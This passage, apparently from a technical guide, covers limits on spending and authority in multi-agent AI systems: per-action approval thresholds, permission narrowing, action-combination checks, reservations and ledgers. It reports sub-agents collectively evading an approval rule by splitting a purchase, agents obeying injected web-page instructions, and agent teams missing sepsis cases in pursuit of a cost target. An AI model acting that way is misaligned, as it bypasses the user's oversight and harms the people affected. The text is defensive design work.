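A limit on total spending doesn't determine what agents may do with the money. Suppose the user in the running example adds a rule to the $120 budget that any purchase over $50 needs the user's approval. The orchestrator finds a $120 boat trip for the team and divides the booking among three sub-agents, which each pay $40.

```
                   payment   over $50?   asks user?   budget left
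first sub-agent      $40        no          no            $80
second sub-agent     $40        no          no            $40
third sub-agent      $40        no          no             $0
```

The allowances add up to $120, so the conservation rule holds. Each payment is below $50, so the software never pauses for approval. But a single agent buying the same trip would have needed approval, and the purchases include a boat trip that nobody mentioned.

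Authority inflation occurs when agents divide a task and together do what one agent would have needed permission to do. This can happen even when the orchestrator isn't trying to avoid the approval rule. It may have assigned each sub-agent four of the team's twelve members to book for because that is a sensible way to share the work, so telling it not to evade approval might change nothing.

Copied permissions, combinations of harmless actions and drifting sub-tasks can widen authority too, and they need different remedies.

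### Thresholds that apply to one action at a time

If agents can make payments of up to $50 each without asking the user, they can spend up to n × $50 in n payments. Three payments can use up a $120 budget. The $50 threshold then protects the user only from purchases that agents can't divide, such as a single $60 ticket.

A per-agent spending threshold has the same weakness. If each agent may spend $50 before it has to ask, an orchestrator with three sub-agents can again spend the whole $120 without asking.

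To fix this, the developer has to compare the threshold with a running total and choose which payments to include in it. The table compares the boat trip with an ordinary event that needs a $35 room, a $36 lunch and $30 of train tickets.

| What the software adds up | Boat trip in three payments | Ordinary event |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never asks | Never asks |
| Payments to the same seller | Asks at the second payment | Never asks |
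| All purchases without approval | Asks at the second payment | Asks about lunch, then about the trains |

Adding up payments by seller interrupts the user less, but it misses a trip that the agents assemble from several sellers, such as a boat from one company and a skipper from another. Adding up all payments also catches such a trip, but it means asking the user two questions about an ordinary event. The orchestrator can reduce these to one by showing the user the whole plan before any agent pays.

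Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes software that checks each action before it reaches a tool. It requires approval when an action's impact score is above a threshold:

```
impact = w1 × irreversibility
       + w2 × blast radius
       + w3 × data sensitivity
```

Blast radius is how much damage an action could do. All three factors range from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the weights. An approval works once, for one exact action, so an agent can't reuse the approval for one payment to make another.

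The software scores each action separately, however, so three small payments could all stay below the threshold. Muruaga's design relies on cumulative limits to catch them. In one test, an agent tried to make three transfers when its limit was two, and the software blocked the third. A limit like that would stop the boat booking too, but only after $80 had been spent.

### Permissions copied to many agents

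When a permission is copied to ten agents, they can use it ten times as fast as one agent could, and on ten things at once. The copying can seem harmless because permissions don't run out.

Suppose venues let customers hold a room for a day without paying. One agent looking for a room might hold three while it compares them. Ten agents with the same permission could hold thirty. The dollar budget can't prevent this because the holds are free. The same goes for emails to suppliers, calendar invitations and requests for quotes. The user would need a separate limit on the number of holds or messages across the whole tree of agents.

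Copied permissions also give an attacker more chances. A web page can contain hidden instructions that lead an agent to misuse its tools. Muruaga cites results from the security company Gray Swan, in which all 13 leading models sometimes obeyed such instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks. If ten agents each met one attack, and their chances of obeying were independent, the probability that at least one obeyed would be:

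```
1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 ≈ 5%
1 − (1 − 0.085)^10 ≈ 59%
```

These figures overstate the everyday risk, because most web pages contain no attack and agents that run on the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A hijacked agent can also misuse only the permissions it has. If nine of the ten agents can search but not make payments, an attacker has to hijack the tenth to steal money directly.

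### Actions that are harmless apart

The dietary-needs agent may have to read a staff file that includes medical notes, and the hire-terms agent has to email the owner of a venue. Neither can leak the notes alone, because the first can't send messages outside the company and the second can't open the file. But the first agent reports to the orchestrator, which may copy the report into the second agent's instructions. If the report includes the notes, the second agent could email them to the venue owner, even though a check on each agent's permissions would find nothing wrong.

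Muruaga proposes a list of action types that must not occur together in one session, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside. The software records each action and blocks any that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also forbid longer sequences, to catch an agent that copies data to a harmless-looking place before sending it on.

Someone has to foresee each combination. On InjecAgent, a public benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The software also has to check actions one at a time, or two agents acting at the same moment could both pass, as with the shared $20 balance described earlier.

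A forbidden pair can also block legitimate work. The caterer needs to know that two guests can't eat nuts, which comes from the staff file. Muruaga therefore lets whoever starts the session declare purposes that exempt a pair, and no agent can add an exemption later.

Even so, the full set of checks makes agents less useful. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a task and an attempted attack. With simulated human approvals, the agent completed the user's task 8.6 percentage points less often than without the checks. When the software refused everything that needed approval, the drop was 13.9 points.

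### Sub-tasks that drift from the request

Instructions can also change as they pass down the tree:

```
user            organise a team event
orchestrator    find out what people can eat
catering agent  collect everyone's health information
```

Each line is a plausible reading of the one above it, but the user never asked anyone to collect health information. Collecting it might cost only a few cents in model charges, so a spending limit won't prevent it. The lowest agent can't easily notice the problem, since it normally sees only its parent's prompt.

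Checking actions against the original request is therefore more useful than checking them against the latest instruction. In Muruaga's design, the person or system that starts the session declares a purpose, the resources and actions that purpose requires, and anything off limits. The software compares every action at every level with that declaration.

To test this, Muruaga inserted harmful tool calls directly into an agent's run, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The checks reduced the success rate of attempted deletions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

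Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. If the task includes adding a meeting to the calendar, the software can't distinguish a false meeting from a real one. It would have similar difficulty with the drifting catering agent, because an email that asks about allergies and one that asks for a full medical history are both emails to staff.

### Narrowing permissions at each hand-over

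A sub-agent should receive only the permissions that its parent has and its own role requires:

```
orchestrator has      search, pay, read calendar, read staff file
"train booker" needs  search, pay, read calendar, change calendar
travel agent gets     search, pay, read calendar
```

The travel agent can't read the staff file, because booking trains doesn't require it. It can't change the calendar either, because its parent had no right to change it and so couldn't pass that right on. Prohibitions accumulate, so the sub-agent has to follow its parent's as well as those that come with its own role.

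Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) state in *When Child Inherits* that a sub-agent's access must stay within what its role allows, and that a parent may not grant access it doesn't have.

Under the rule, a sub-agent never gets more permissions than its parent, but it may get just as many. If the developer defines a "general assistant" role that requires every permission, the overlap between the role's permissions and the parent's is everything the parent has. Someone still has to write narrow roles, and software rather than the parent agent should work out the overlap.

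This is easy enough when one program runs all the agents. But when a sub-agent contacts another company's booking service, the service needs a way to check what the agent may do. One approach is for the agent to carry a token, a digitally signed statement of its permissions (unrelated to the tokens that models read and write).

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents such a system. The first block of a token, signed for the principal, lists the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of hand-overs. Each agent that delegates work adds a signed block that can only tighten these terms. In Prakash's example, the orchestrator may use any tool and spend up to $5.00. It allows a research agent to search, browse and spend up to $0.50, and that agent allows its own sub-agent to search and spend up to $0.10.

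Each block must also give a reason for the hand-over, so that an auditor can see where a task began to drift. But the software only checks that the field isn't empty, so a reason like "collect everyone's health information" would pass.

In Prakash's tests, the software refused all 100 attempts to widen a token's permissions. In a separate test, it refused all 600 attempts, made up of six prepared attacks repeated 100 times each. These results show that the checks work as designed, but not how the system would handle an attack Prakash didn't think of.

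Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, makes a similar proposal that specifies in more detail what each tool may do. Its tokens list tools and limit the values an agent may give them. The orchestrator's token might allow payments of up to $100 to any of five companies. The orchestrator can then use it to make a token for the travel agent that allows payments of up to $40, and only to the rail company.

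The orchestrator can do this without contacting whoever issued its own token. The booking service then checks, at every link in the chain, that the child's token doesn't add tools, loosen a limit or expire later than its parent's. The service must refuse the request if it finds a kind of limit it doesn't recognize.

Niyikiza's proposal is an individual draft from June 2026 that the internet's standards body hasn't adopted, so a developer can't assume that other companies' services will accept these tokens.

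### Why a token is not a balance

Suppose the orchestrator holds a token that allows it to spend up to $100. It makes one token for the travel agent and one for the catering agent, each with the same $100 limit. Both tokens are valid because neither is broader than the orchestrator's, but together the two agents can spend $200.

Prakash acknowledges this limitation. The amount in an AIP token is a ceiling for that token, and the software that checks the token doesn't track what the agent has spent. The system that runs the agents has to add up the spending. The limitation applies to a single agent too, since the token doesn't change after the first $100 payment.

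Niyikiza's tokens can limit the size of a payment but not the number or order of payments an agent makes. For payments and other irreversible actions, the service must reject a second copy of the same signed request. But the agent can sign a new request under the same token, so three payments of $40 would each pass a $50 limit.

The user's approval rule can also be lost when an agent delegates a task. Niyikiza leaves approvals out of the basic check, so a rule such as "ask before spending over $50" needs an extension that defines how the requirement passes from parent to child. Without that extension, the service would have no instruction to ask the user.

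Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain why better tokens wouldn't solve the spending problem. Two sub-agents can hold the same narrow permission when there is only enough money for one of them to use it. The main attraction of these tokens is that a service can verify either one without contacting anyone, but this also means the service has no record of what the other agent has just spent elsewhere.

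The system therefore needs either a shared ledger or a budget divided in advance. With a ledger, the booking service checks the token to see whether the agent may buy train tickets, then charges the ledger to see whether there is enough money. Zhu and Wang show that if agents might lose contact with the ledger, shared money can't safely remain available to all of them. An agent that has to keep spending while cut off therefore needs its own share set aside beforehand.

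### Six ceilings in *Bounded Agents*

Some actions in this section cost little or no money, so a dollar budget can't limit them. Muruaga extends budgets to cover these actions, with six ceilings that the system sets at the start of a session. The settings in the last column are examples for the team event.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Hand-overs from one agent to the next | Two levels below the orchestrator |
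| Blast radius | The accumulated damage scores of what the agents use | 1.0, where the staff file scores 0.4 |
| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo | Two non-refundable payments |
| Sensitivity class | How sensitive the data may be | Internal, but not medical |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions across separate areas | Staff records never mix with supplier emails |
| Compute cost | The cost of running the agents | $15 |

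No agent can raise these ceilings, and a child's ceilings can be no higher than its parent's. Each child also starts with its parent's consumption counted against its ceilings. If the orchestrator has used 0.2 of a blast-radius ceiling of 1.0, the travel agent can use at most 0.8.

Muruaga proves that an agent's possible blast radius is never larger than its parent's. The proof follows a single line of agents from the user downwards, so it doesn't add up what siblings do. Suppose the travel and catering agents both start at 0.2 and the system keeps a separate count for each. Each can use another 0.8, so the tree can reach 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.8, although each line stays within 1.0. To hold the whole tree to 1.0, every agent has to add to the same counter. Muruaga's 99 delegation tests also follow chains, of two to eight hand-overs, so a developer would need separate tests for several siblings.

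The paper reports 3,154 test cases, and its best results are on data theft. When harmful calls were inserted into the run, data theft succeeded 75 to 100% of the time without the checks in the four areas Muruaga tested, and the checks reduced that to zero. But the list of forbidden combinations and the check against the declared purpose accounted for most of that reduction. There is less evidence for the ceilings, and it comes mainly from scenarios that Muruaga wrote, such as the three transfers.

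The checks didn't stop 60.4% of the InjecAgent attacks that do harm directly instead of stealing data, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. The software keeps a separate history for each session, so it also let through an attack that Muruaga spread over two sessions. All the benchmarks are artificial, so it isn't clear how often the checks would help or get in the way in a company's daily work.

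### What products give a sub-agent by default

In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can list the tools that each type of sub-agent may use. Anthropic says that if the developer leaves out the list, the sub-agent gets every tool available to sub-agents. If there is a list, any tool not on it is absent from the sub-agent's session, so the sub-agent can't request it.

Claude can also launch a built-in general-purpose sub-agent when the developer hasn't defined any. A developer who has restricted a "train booker" sub-agent should therefore decide whether to switch off the general-purpose one, which requires a separate setting.

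An OpenClaw sub-agent starts with the tool rules of its parent or of the agent its parent calls on. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, the software then removes certain tools from every sub-agent, such as the one for scheduling jobs. An operator can restrict the remaining tools with a list. Without one, a sub-agent that only compares menus may keep tools it doesn't need, because the software removes the same tools whatever the task.

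Cai and colleagues reported in May that OpenClaw didn't enforce their access rule. By default, OpenClaw gave its sub-agents nearly every tool, regardless of role.

OpenClaw also lets an operator make an exception to the narrowing rule. With the operator's permission, an agent that isn't allowed to run commands may hand work to a named coding agent that is allowed to. The coding agent can't pass this exception on to a third agent. Only the operator can grant the exception, so it respects the principle that new authority has to come from above. But the first agent's list of tools no longer shows everything it can get done.

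Removing a tool may not be enough if the agent still has the login details for an account. When an OpenClaw sub-agent starts, the software loads that agent's own credentials and adds the shared ones as a fallback. The agent's own credentials take priority where the two conflict, but the shared ones otherwise remain available. So giving the travel agent its own login for the rail site doesn't take away the shared login for the hotel site. According to OpenClaw, it doesn't yet support fully separate credentials for each agent. An operator who needs separation should therefore keep sensitive accounts out of the shared set.

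### When no agent checks the whole

Every agent can stay within its permissions and the combined result can still be bad, because none of them looks at the whole task. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but behaved less in line with the values their developer had trained into them.

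In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. In their main experiments, either one agent built a piece of software alone or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The manager and coding agents all ran on the same model as the single agent.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so treating 27 patients brought the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

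Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor guide to what a team will do, and so is testing a team on a different task.

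The transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether the agents had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

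That is good evidence for the explanation, with two reservations. The language model that classified the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with the right to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. The recommender results were similar, except that teams using Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind. The tests used only Claude models,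 so teams built on other companies' models may respond differently.

None of these experiments involved spending limits, but the boat trip has the same structure. Each sub-agent sees a $40 payment within its allowance, and no one is responsible for noticing that the three payments buy one thing. Software can add up the payments, but judging whether the plan is still what the user asked for is harder and is a job for a designated checker.

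Such a checker is hard to give narrow permissions, because it has to read all of the work to test the whole. In the experiment it could also change everything, which makes it the most dangerous agent for an attacker to control. For the team event, the checker would only need permission to see every planned purchase and pause any of them, not to pay for anything.

### What to count for the whole tree

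For each limit, the user can imagine ten copies of an agent that all go up to it. If the result would be unacceptable, the limit has to apply to the tree as a whole. For the team event, that gives a short list:

| What to count across all agents | Example of a limit | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without the user's approval | $50 in total | A $120 trip in three payments |
| Payments that nobody can refund | Two | Deposits on several rooms |
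| Free holds and bookings | Three at a time | Thirty rooms on hold |
| Messages to people outside the company | Twenty | Ten agents writing to the same venues |
| People whose records the agents open | The twelve on the team | A search through every employee's file |
| Forbidden combinations of actions | Reading medical notes and emailing a supplier | A leak that involves two agents |

Other limits can stay with the individual agent. Tool lists and expiry times are safe to copy because ten agents that can search for trains but not pay still can't pay as a group, and ten copies of a token that expires on Friday still expire on Friday. A maximum size for a single payment is also worth setting for each agent because it limits how much one mistake can cost, but it can't replace the limit in the first row of the table.

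## Stopping spending in time and accounting for failed work

A limit on the whole tree can still fail if the software checks it too late. Suppose the ledger for the team event has a few cents left, and ten agents each request a model call that could cost up to $2. If the software only checks that the balance is above zero, it allows all ten. By the time the costs reach the ledger, the tree may be almost $20 over its limit.

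Overshoot is the amount a system spends beyond a limit before it stops. When software adds up costs after each call, the overshoot depends on how many calls are in flight, meaning that they have started but not finished:

```
overshoot ≤ calls in flight × most that one call can cost
```

### When the software checks

| What the software does | Most that the ten agents can overspend |
|---|---|
| Counts steps | No dollar limit at all |
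| Checks the cost before launching an agent | Whatever the running agents go on to spend |
| Checks the cost after each call | $20 |
| Reserves the maximum cost before each call | Nothing, if the maximum is right |

A step count limits spending only loosely, since one step can cost far more than another. Checking costs after each call, as Codex's shared ledger does, does limit spending, but the software can determine a call's price only after the principal owes it.

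Some software checks spending even less often. The file *budget.rs* in car_multi, a Rust library for coordinating agents, adds up the costs that agents report and refuses to launch another agent once the total reaches a limit. According to its comments, spending can exceed the limit by as much as one agent spends, or by as much as a whole batch spends if several agents start together. The dollar limit doesn't restrict the first batch, because all its agents pass the check before any of them has reported a cost.

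The library's separate cap on the number of agents is exact because the software checks and updates the count in one indivisible step. In one of the library's tests, 16 threads make 1,600 attempts to launch an agent under a cap of 50, and the test passes only if exactly 50 succeed.

A developer who can only check spending after each call can set the limit below the budget to leave room for overshoot. With ten agents and calls of at most $2, a limit of $100 keeps the tree's spending within $120. The drawback is that the last $20 is unavailable for new calls even when only one agent is running.

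### Reserving the maximum cost

A reservation avoids this by setting aside money only for calls that are about to start:

1. The software estimates the cost of the prompt and adds the cost of the longest answer the call allows.
2. In one indivisible step, it compares that maximum with the unreserved balance, then either sets the money aside or refuses the call.
3. The agent makes the call.
4. The software charges the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

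If the ledger has $5 left, two of the ten $2 calls can start, and the other eight have to wait. Purchases are simpler because the price is usually known, so the software can reserve exactly $30 for $30 train tickets.

Khan proves that a system like this stays within its cap if the estimate of the prompt is never too low and the provider respects the limit on the answer's length, keeps its prices fixed during the run and reports usage truthfully.

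### How the checks performed

Khan compared the checks on a task in which an agent keeps retrying, based on a bug report from the catalogue described earlier. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and had a cap of $0.02. Five existing mechanisms exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs. Khan's own library, which reserves the maximum cost before each call, stayed within it in all 30.

Three of the five mechanisms were step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Those limits aren't designed to control dollar spending, but Khan included them because some users rely on them for that. The other two, a cost-tracking add-on and a proxy called LiteLLM, add up the cost after each call.

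The 30 runs amount to roughly one independent observation per mechanism, because Khan used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical each time. A further test of 160 runs, with two models and four levels of randomness, is better evidence. In those runs, reservation never exceeded the cap and never wrongly refused a call.

In another test, Khan used three smaller models and a cap of $0.0054. The table gives average spending as a share of that cap, over ten runs each:

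| Mechanism | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost-tracking add-on | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM proxy | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation | 12% | 0% | 34% |

With AutoGen's limit of four turns, one model spent a third of the cap and another spent nine times the cap. A step limit that keeps spending under the cap with one model can therefore fail to do so with another.

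The mechanisms that checked after each call did much better, and their overshoot looks large partly because the cap was about half a cent. With the same check, a single agent making 20-cent calls under a $120 budget would overshoot by less than 20 cents. Reservation matters more when calls are expensive or many agents run at once.

The 0% for reservation on Claude Haiku 4.5 means the agent did no work. The software estimated that even the first call might exceed the cap, so it blocked that call. A report that a system never overspent should also state how many calls went ahead.

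The benefit also depends on the quality of the estimate. Khan tried a Python version of the library with a cruder estimate, and it spent 168% of the cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on Llama. A four-line Python counter that used the Rust library's estimates matched the Rust library on single-agent tasks.

### Three sub-agents and a cap of 60

The software also has to stop multiple agents from relying on the same money. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. A call cost 0.023 cents, and the software estimated that it could cost 0.031 cents.

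| How the sub-agents got their money | Cap | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split into 20 each | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split into 33 each | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents read a balance of 60 and each started a call before any of the costs reached the ledger. The total came to 69.

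A lock lets only one agent at a time check the balance and make a reservation. The first sub-agent reserved 31, which left 29, so the software refused the other two. Calls can still run in parallel because each agent holds the lock only while making its reservation.

If the refused sub-agents had waited, a second call could have gone ahead. The first call cost only 23, so when it finished the balance would have risen to 37, enough to reserve another call. The two calls would have cost 46 in total. A harness should therefore distinguish between money that other agents have reserved, which may become available again, and money they have spent.

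Splitting the 60-unit cap into three shares of 20 allowed no calls, even though 60 units could have paid for two. Better estimates wouldn't have helped, because a call actually cost 23, more than any sub-agent's share. A locked shared budget gets more work done than an even split when money is tight, but with a cap of 93 or more, either would let all three calls start together.

Splitting has a different advantage in Khan's library, where the Rust compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it, so a developer can't introduce the unlocked check by mistake. A shared budget is just as safe, but only if someone writes the lock correctly and uses it for every payment. Most of the agent frameworks in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no such compiler check.

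Khan lists several limitations. The program is a small reconstruction of the fault, not taken from a product, and the 30 repetitions of each setup were again nearly identical. The unlocked version overspends only if the three calls together exceed the cap. With a cap of 100, it would have spent the same 69 and looked safe, so a developer who tests with a generous budget can miss the fault.

### The price of caution

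By default, Khan's library reserves about four to six times a call's actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so some very large reservations raised the average.

Much of the excess comes from how the library estimates the number of tokens in the prompt. It counts each byte of text as a token, although a token usually covers several characters. For Anthropic's models, it also doubles the estimate, because tool descriptions can use more tokens than their length suggests.

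A more precise method, which learns from earlier calls, lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost without slowing the calls. Counting the prompt's tokens exactly brought reservations within about 10% of the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

The unused part of a reservation returns to the budget when the call ends, so large reservations mostly reduce how many agents can work at once. If each call reserves $2 and costs 40 cents, ten agents making one call each reserve $20 to spend $4. With $6 left, only three calls could start at once, although the money would pay for 15.

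Large reservations can also leave some of the budget unused. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave a single agent 40 small tasks with a total cap of $0.05. The software allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, spending $0.0404 in total. The remaining money could have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the software had to reserve about a cent for each task, which was slightly more than remained. A harness could use more of its budget by limiting answers to a shorter length near the end, which makes each reservation smaller.

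In a second test with Rig, four sub-agents shared the $0.05 budget and together spent $0.04. They made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, because the software served requests in the order they arrived. Reservations limit total spending, but they don't stop one agent from using up money that another needs.

### Hidden reasoning

Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for those tokens too. Khan reported in 2026 that this reasoning could be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the limit on an answer's length didn't cover it. A reservation based on that limit could therefore be far too small.

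Khan recommends setting the provider's limit on reasoning tokens and reserving enough to cover the full limit. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation. On workloads that needed little reasoning, Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Developers should check whether each model's answer limit includes reasoning tokens, because that determines whether reasoning needs a separate reservation.

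### Calls that fail or report the wrong cost

Failed work can cost as much as successful work, but the software may not record that cost. In car_multi, an agent that fails doesn't return its token count, so its spending isn't added to the ledger. If an orchestrator keeps replacing sub-agents that fail, the bill could keep growing while the ledger shows almost no spending.

Usage can also go unreported when someone cancels an answer while the model is still writing it, because the provider normally reports usage at the end. When a call fails, Khan's library counts the full reserved amount as spent. This probably overstates the cost, but it prevents the agent tree from spending the same money again.

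A provider can also underreport the cost of a successful call. Khan simulated this using recorded costs from real calls, with 1,000 runs for each level of error. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 runs exceeded the cap, and the average overshoot was 14% of the cap. When it reported a fifth, every run exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%.

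### A payment whose reply never arrives

A lost reply is more dangerous for purchases, because a seller may complete a payment long after the agent that sent it has stopped running. Zhu and Wang analyse this problem. Suppose the tree has spent $90 of its $120, and the travel agent holds the last $30 for train tickets.

1. The travel agent sends the payment. The rail company receives it, but its reply gets lost.
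2. The orchestrator waits a minute, assumes that the payment failed and takes back the $30.
3. It gives the $30 to the catering agent, which buys lunch.
4. The rail company completes the original payment.

The tree has now spent $150. The orchestrator never allocated more than its recorded balance, so a check of the conservation rule would have passed at every step.

A longer wait wouldn't solve this. The orchestrator receives no reply whether the payment never reached the rail company or it went through and the reply is late. Taking the money back is safe only in the first case, and the orchestrator can't tell the two apart.

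The $30 therefore has to stay charged to the budget until someone finds out what happened. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, money in this position can leave it in only three ways:

- **The seller provides a receipt.** The system charges the actual price and returns any remainder.
- **The seller proves that no payment happened or ever will.** The system returns the full amount. The seller must also block the original request, or a delayed copy could still go through.
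- **Someone writes the money off.** Nobody can spend it again, even if the payment later turns out to have failed.

The ledger then has to account for every dollar under one of six headings:

```
budget = available + in transit + reserved
       + uncertain + spent + written off
```

Money is in transit when one agent has sent it to another that hasn't accepted it yet. Reserved money is set aside for a payment that hasn't left the system, so the software can safely release it if the agent crashes. The software records the money as uncertain just before sending the payment. If it waited until afterwards, a crash between the two steps could leave a payment with no record.

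If the system reserved $10 and the receipt shows $7.30, it returns $2.70 to the budget. A duplicate receipt changes nothing. A different receipt showing $8.20 for the same reservation contradicts the first, so the system rejects it and someone has to investigate.

The unique request keys that Sharma and Shah suggest wouldn't have prevented the overspending here, because the tickets and the lunch were separate purchases with separate keys.

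An old agent may also keep running after the orchestrator replaces it. Zhu and Wang give each new holder of the money a higher version number, and the payment gateway refuses new requests with an old number. Checking the number only in the ledger isn't enough if the old agent can still reach the gateway.

This protocol can freeze money for a long time. If the rail company cannot look up a payment, the $30 may stay frozen until someone writes it off. For large purchases, a seller that can confirm what happened to a request is a better choice. A faulty agent could also freeze money by starting many payments and never finishing them, so Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much each sub-agent can reserve.

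### When two branches merge

In an agent tree, every sub-agent has one parent, but some systems let two branches give work to the same sub-agent. For example, the venue and catering agents might both ask a scheduling agent to match the lunch delivery to the room's opening hours. Each tells the scheduling agent that $20 is available for the job.

The scheduling agent has $40 if each parent has set aside its own $20, but only $20 if both parents are reporting the same $20 that the orchestrator set aside. Their messages look the same in both cases, so the system can't safely add up the amounts that parents report.

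Zhu and Wang solve this by tracking where each dollar came from, as if it had a serial number. The system may merge two allowances only if they have no dollars in common and both are still valid. The merge closes the old allowances in the same step that creates the new one. Otherwise, the venue agent could take back its $20 and the scheduling agent could still accept the same money through an old message.

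In a test of the rule on a small model with four units of budget, removing the checks for overlap and for outdated allowances turned the four units into eight. Because both checks were removed together, the test doesn't show what each one prevents separately.

A simpler approach is to keep the two allowances separate and charge each purchase to one of them. If the outcome of a branch's payment is uncertain, the branch can pass on only money not involved in that payment.

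### When agents lose contact

If agents on different computers lose their connection to the shared ledger, shared money can't safely stay available to all of them, and Zhu and Wang's proof shows why.

Suppose $30 remains, and the travel and catering agents both have that figure when they lose contact. A system that always lets agents continue must approve a $30 purchase by either agent when the other has nothing to buy. If both try to make a $30 purchase, neither can detect the other's, so each proceeds as it would have alone, and together they spend $60.

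Dividing the money in advance prevents this. If the travel sub-agent has $18 and the catering sub-agent has $12, each can spend its share without asking, but neither can use the other's.

Nested ceilings don't prevent overspending if they add up to more than the budget. The ceilings in the earlier example added up to $137 on a budget of $120. If every agent lost contact and checked only its own ceiling, the tree could spend the full $137. A developer who expects interruptions can give each agent a small fixed share of the budget to spend while offline and keep the rest in the ledger.

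If the connection fails during a transfer, the transfer needs the same caution as a lost payment. The sender can't take the money back just because the recipient hasn't replied, since the recipient may already have accepted it. The money stays in transit until both sides agree on who owns it.

### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang's guarantees depend on several conditions:

- Every payment goes through the controlled gateway.
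- The databases don't lose or corrupt records they have saved.
- Nobody can forge a budget or a receipt.
- The gateway recognizes repeated requests, refuses outdated ones and can report what happened to earlier ones.
- No purchase costs more than the amount reserved for it.
- Receipts are complete and never contradict each other.

Any limit fails if the agents have another way to pay. The other conditions depend partly on sellers. If a seller sends receipts but can't look up old requests, money may stay frozen indefinitely, though the total still holds. If the only evidence of a payment is the agent's own report, the ledger may add up but not match what the principal owes.

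The proof also applies to each approved budget separately. If a company approves $120 for the same event twice, the system correctly enforces two limits of $120.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype with invented payments and no live language model. They ran ten scenarios and forced processes to crash nine times, and spending never exceeded the limit. Their checker caught a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout. They also checked all 16,592 possible states of a model with two units of budget and two agents.

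These tests give some confidence in the rules for crashes and lost replies, but they don't show how the system would work with real sellers. The prototype doesn't include transfers between separate databases or merged branches, so the evidence for those comes only from the proofs and small models. Both authors work for Accentrust, which develops technology for governing agents, and they haven't released the test code with the paper.

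## Tracing what the tree has spent and testing its limit

A ledger that records only total spending is enough to enforce the $120 limit, but not to explain the bill. If the event costs $104 and the user expected $80, the user needs to know which agent spent the extra $24, what it bought, and why it stopped.

### What to record for each charge

Suppose the trains agent buys tickets for slightly less than expected. A full record of the payment might look like this:

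```
root task     team event, $120, approved by the user
agent         trains (launch 9)
parent        travel (launch 4)
grant         travel's $35 ceiling
action        train tickets, request 0417
reserved      $30.00
charged       $28.60, from the seller's receipt
agent ended   finished
```

The harness copies the root task onto every agent's records, so one search finds all the spending on the event. The records also name each agent's parent, so the spending of a branch can be added up. Each launch needs its own number because names can repeat. If the orchestrator launches nine travel agents in turn, all nine may be called "travel".

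The grant is the approval that the money came from. If a manager adds $22 for train tickets only, the user can check the grant to see whether an agent spent that money on lunch.

Recording both the reserved and the charged amount helps find errors. A charge above its reservation means the estimate was too low, so the limit may not hold. A reservation that never turns into a charge may belong to a payment whose outcome nobody knows.

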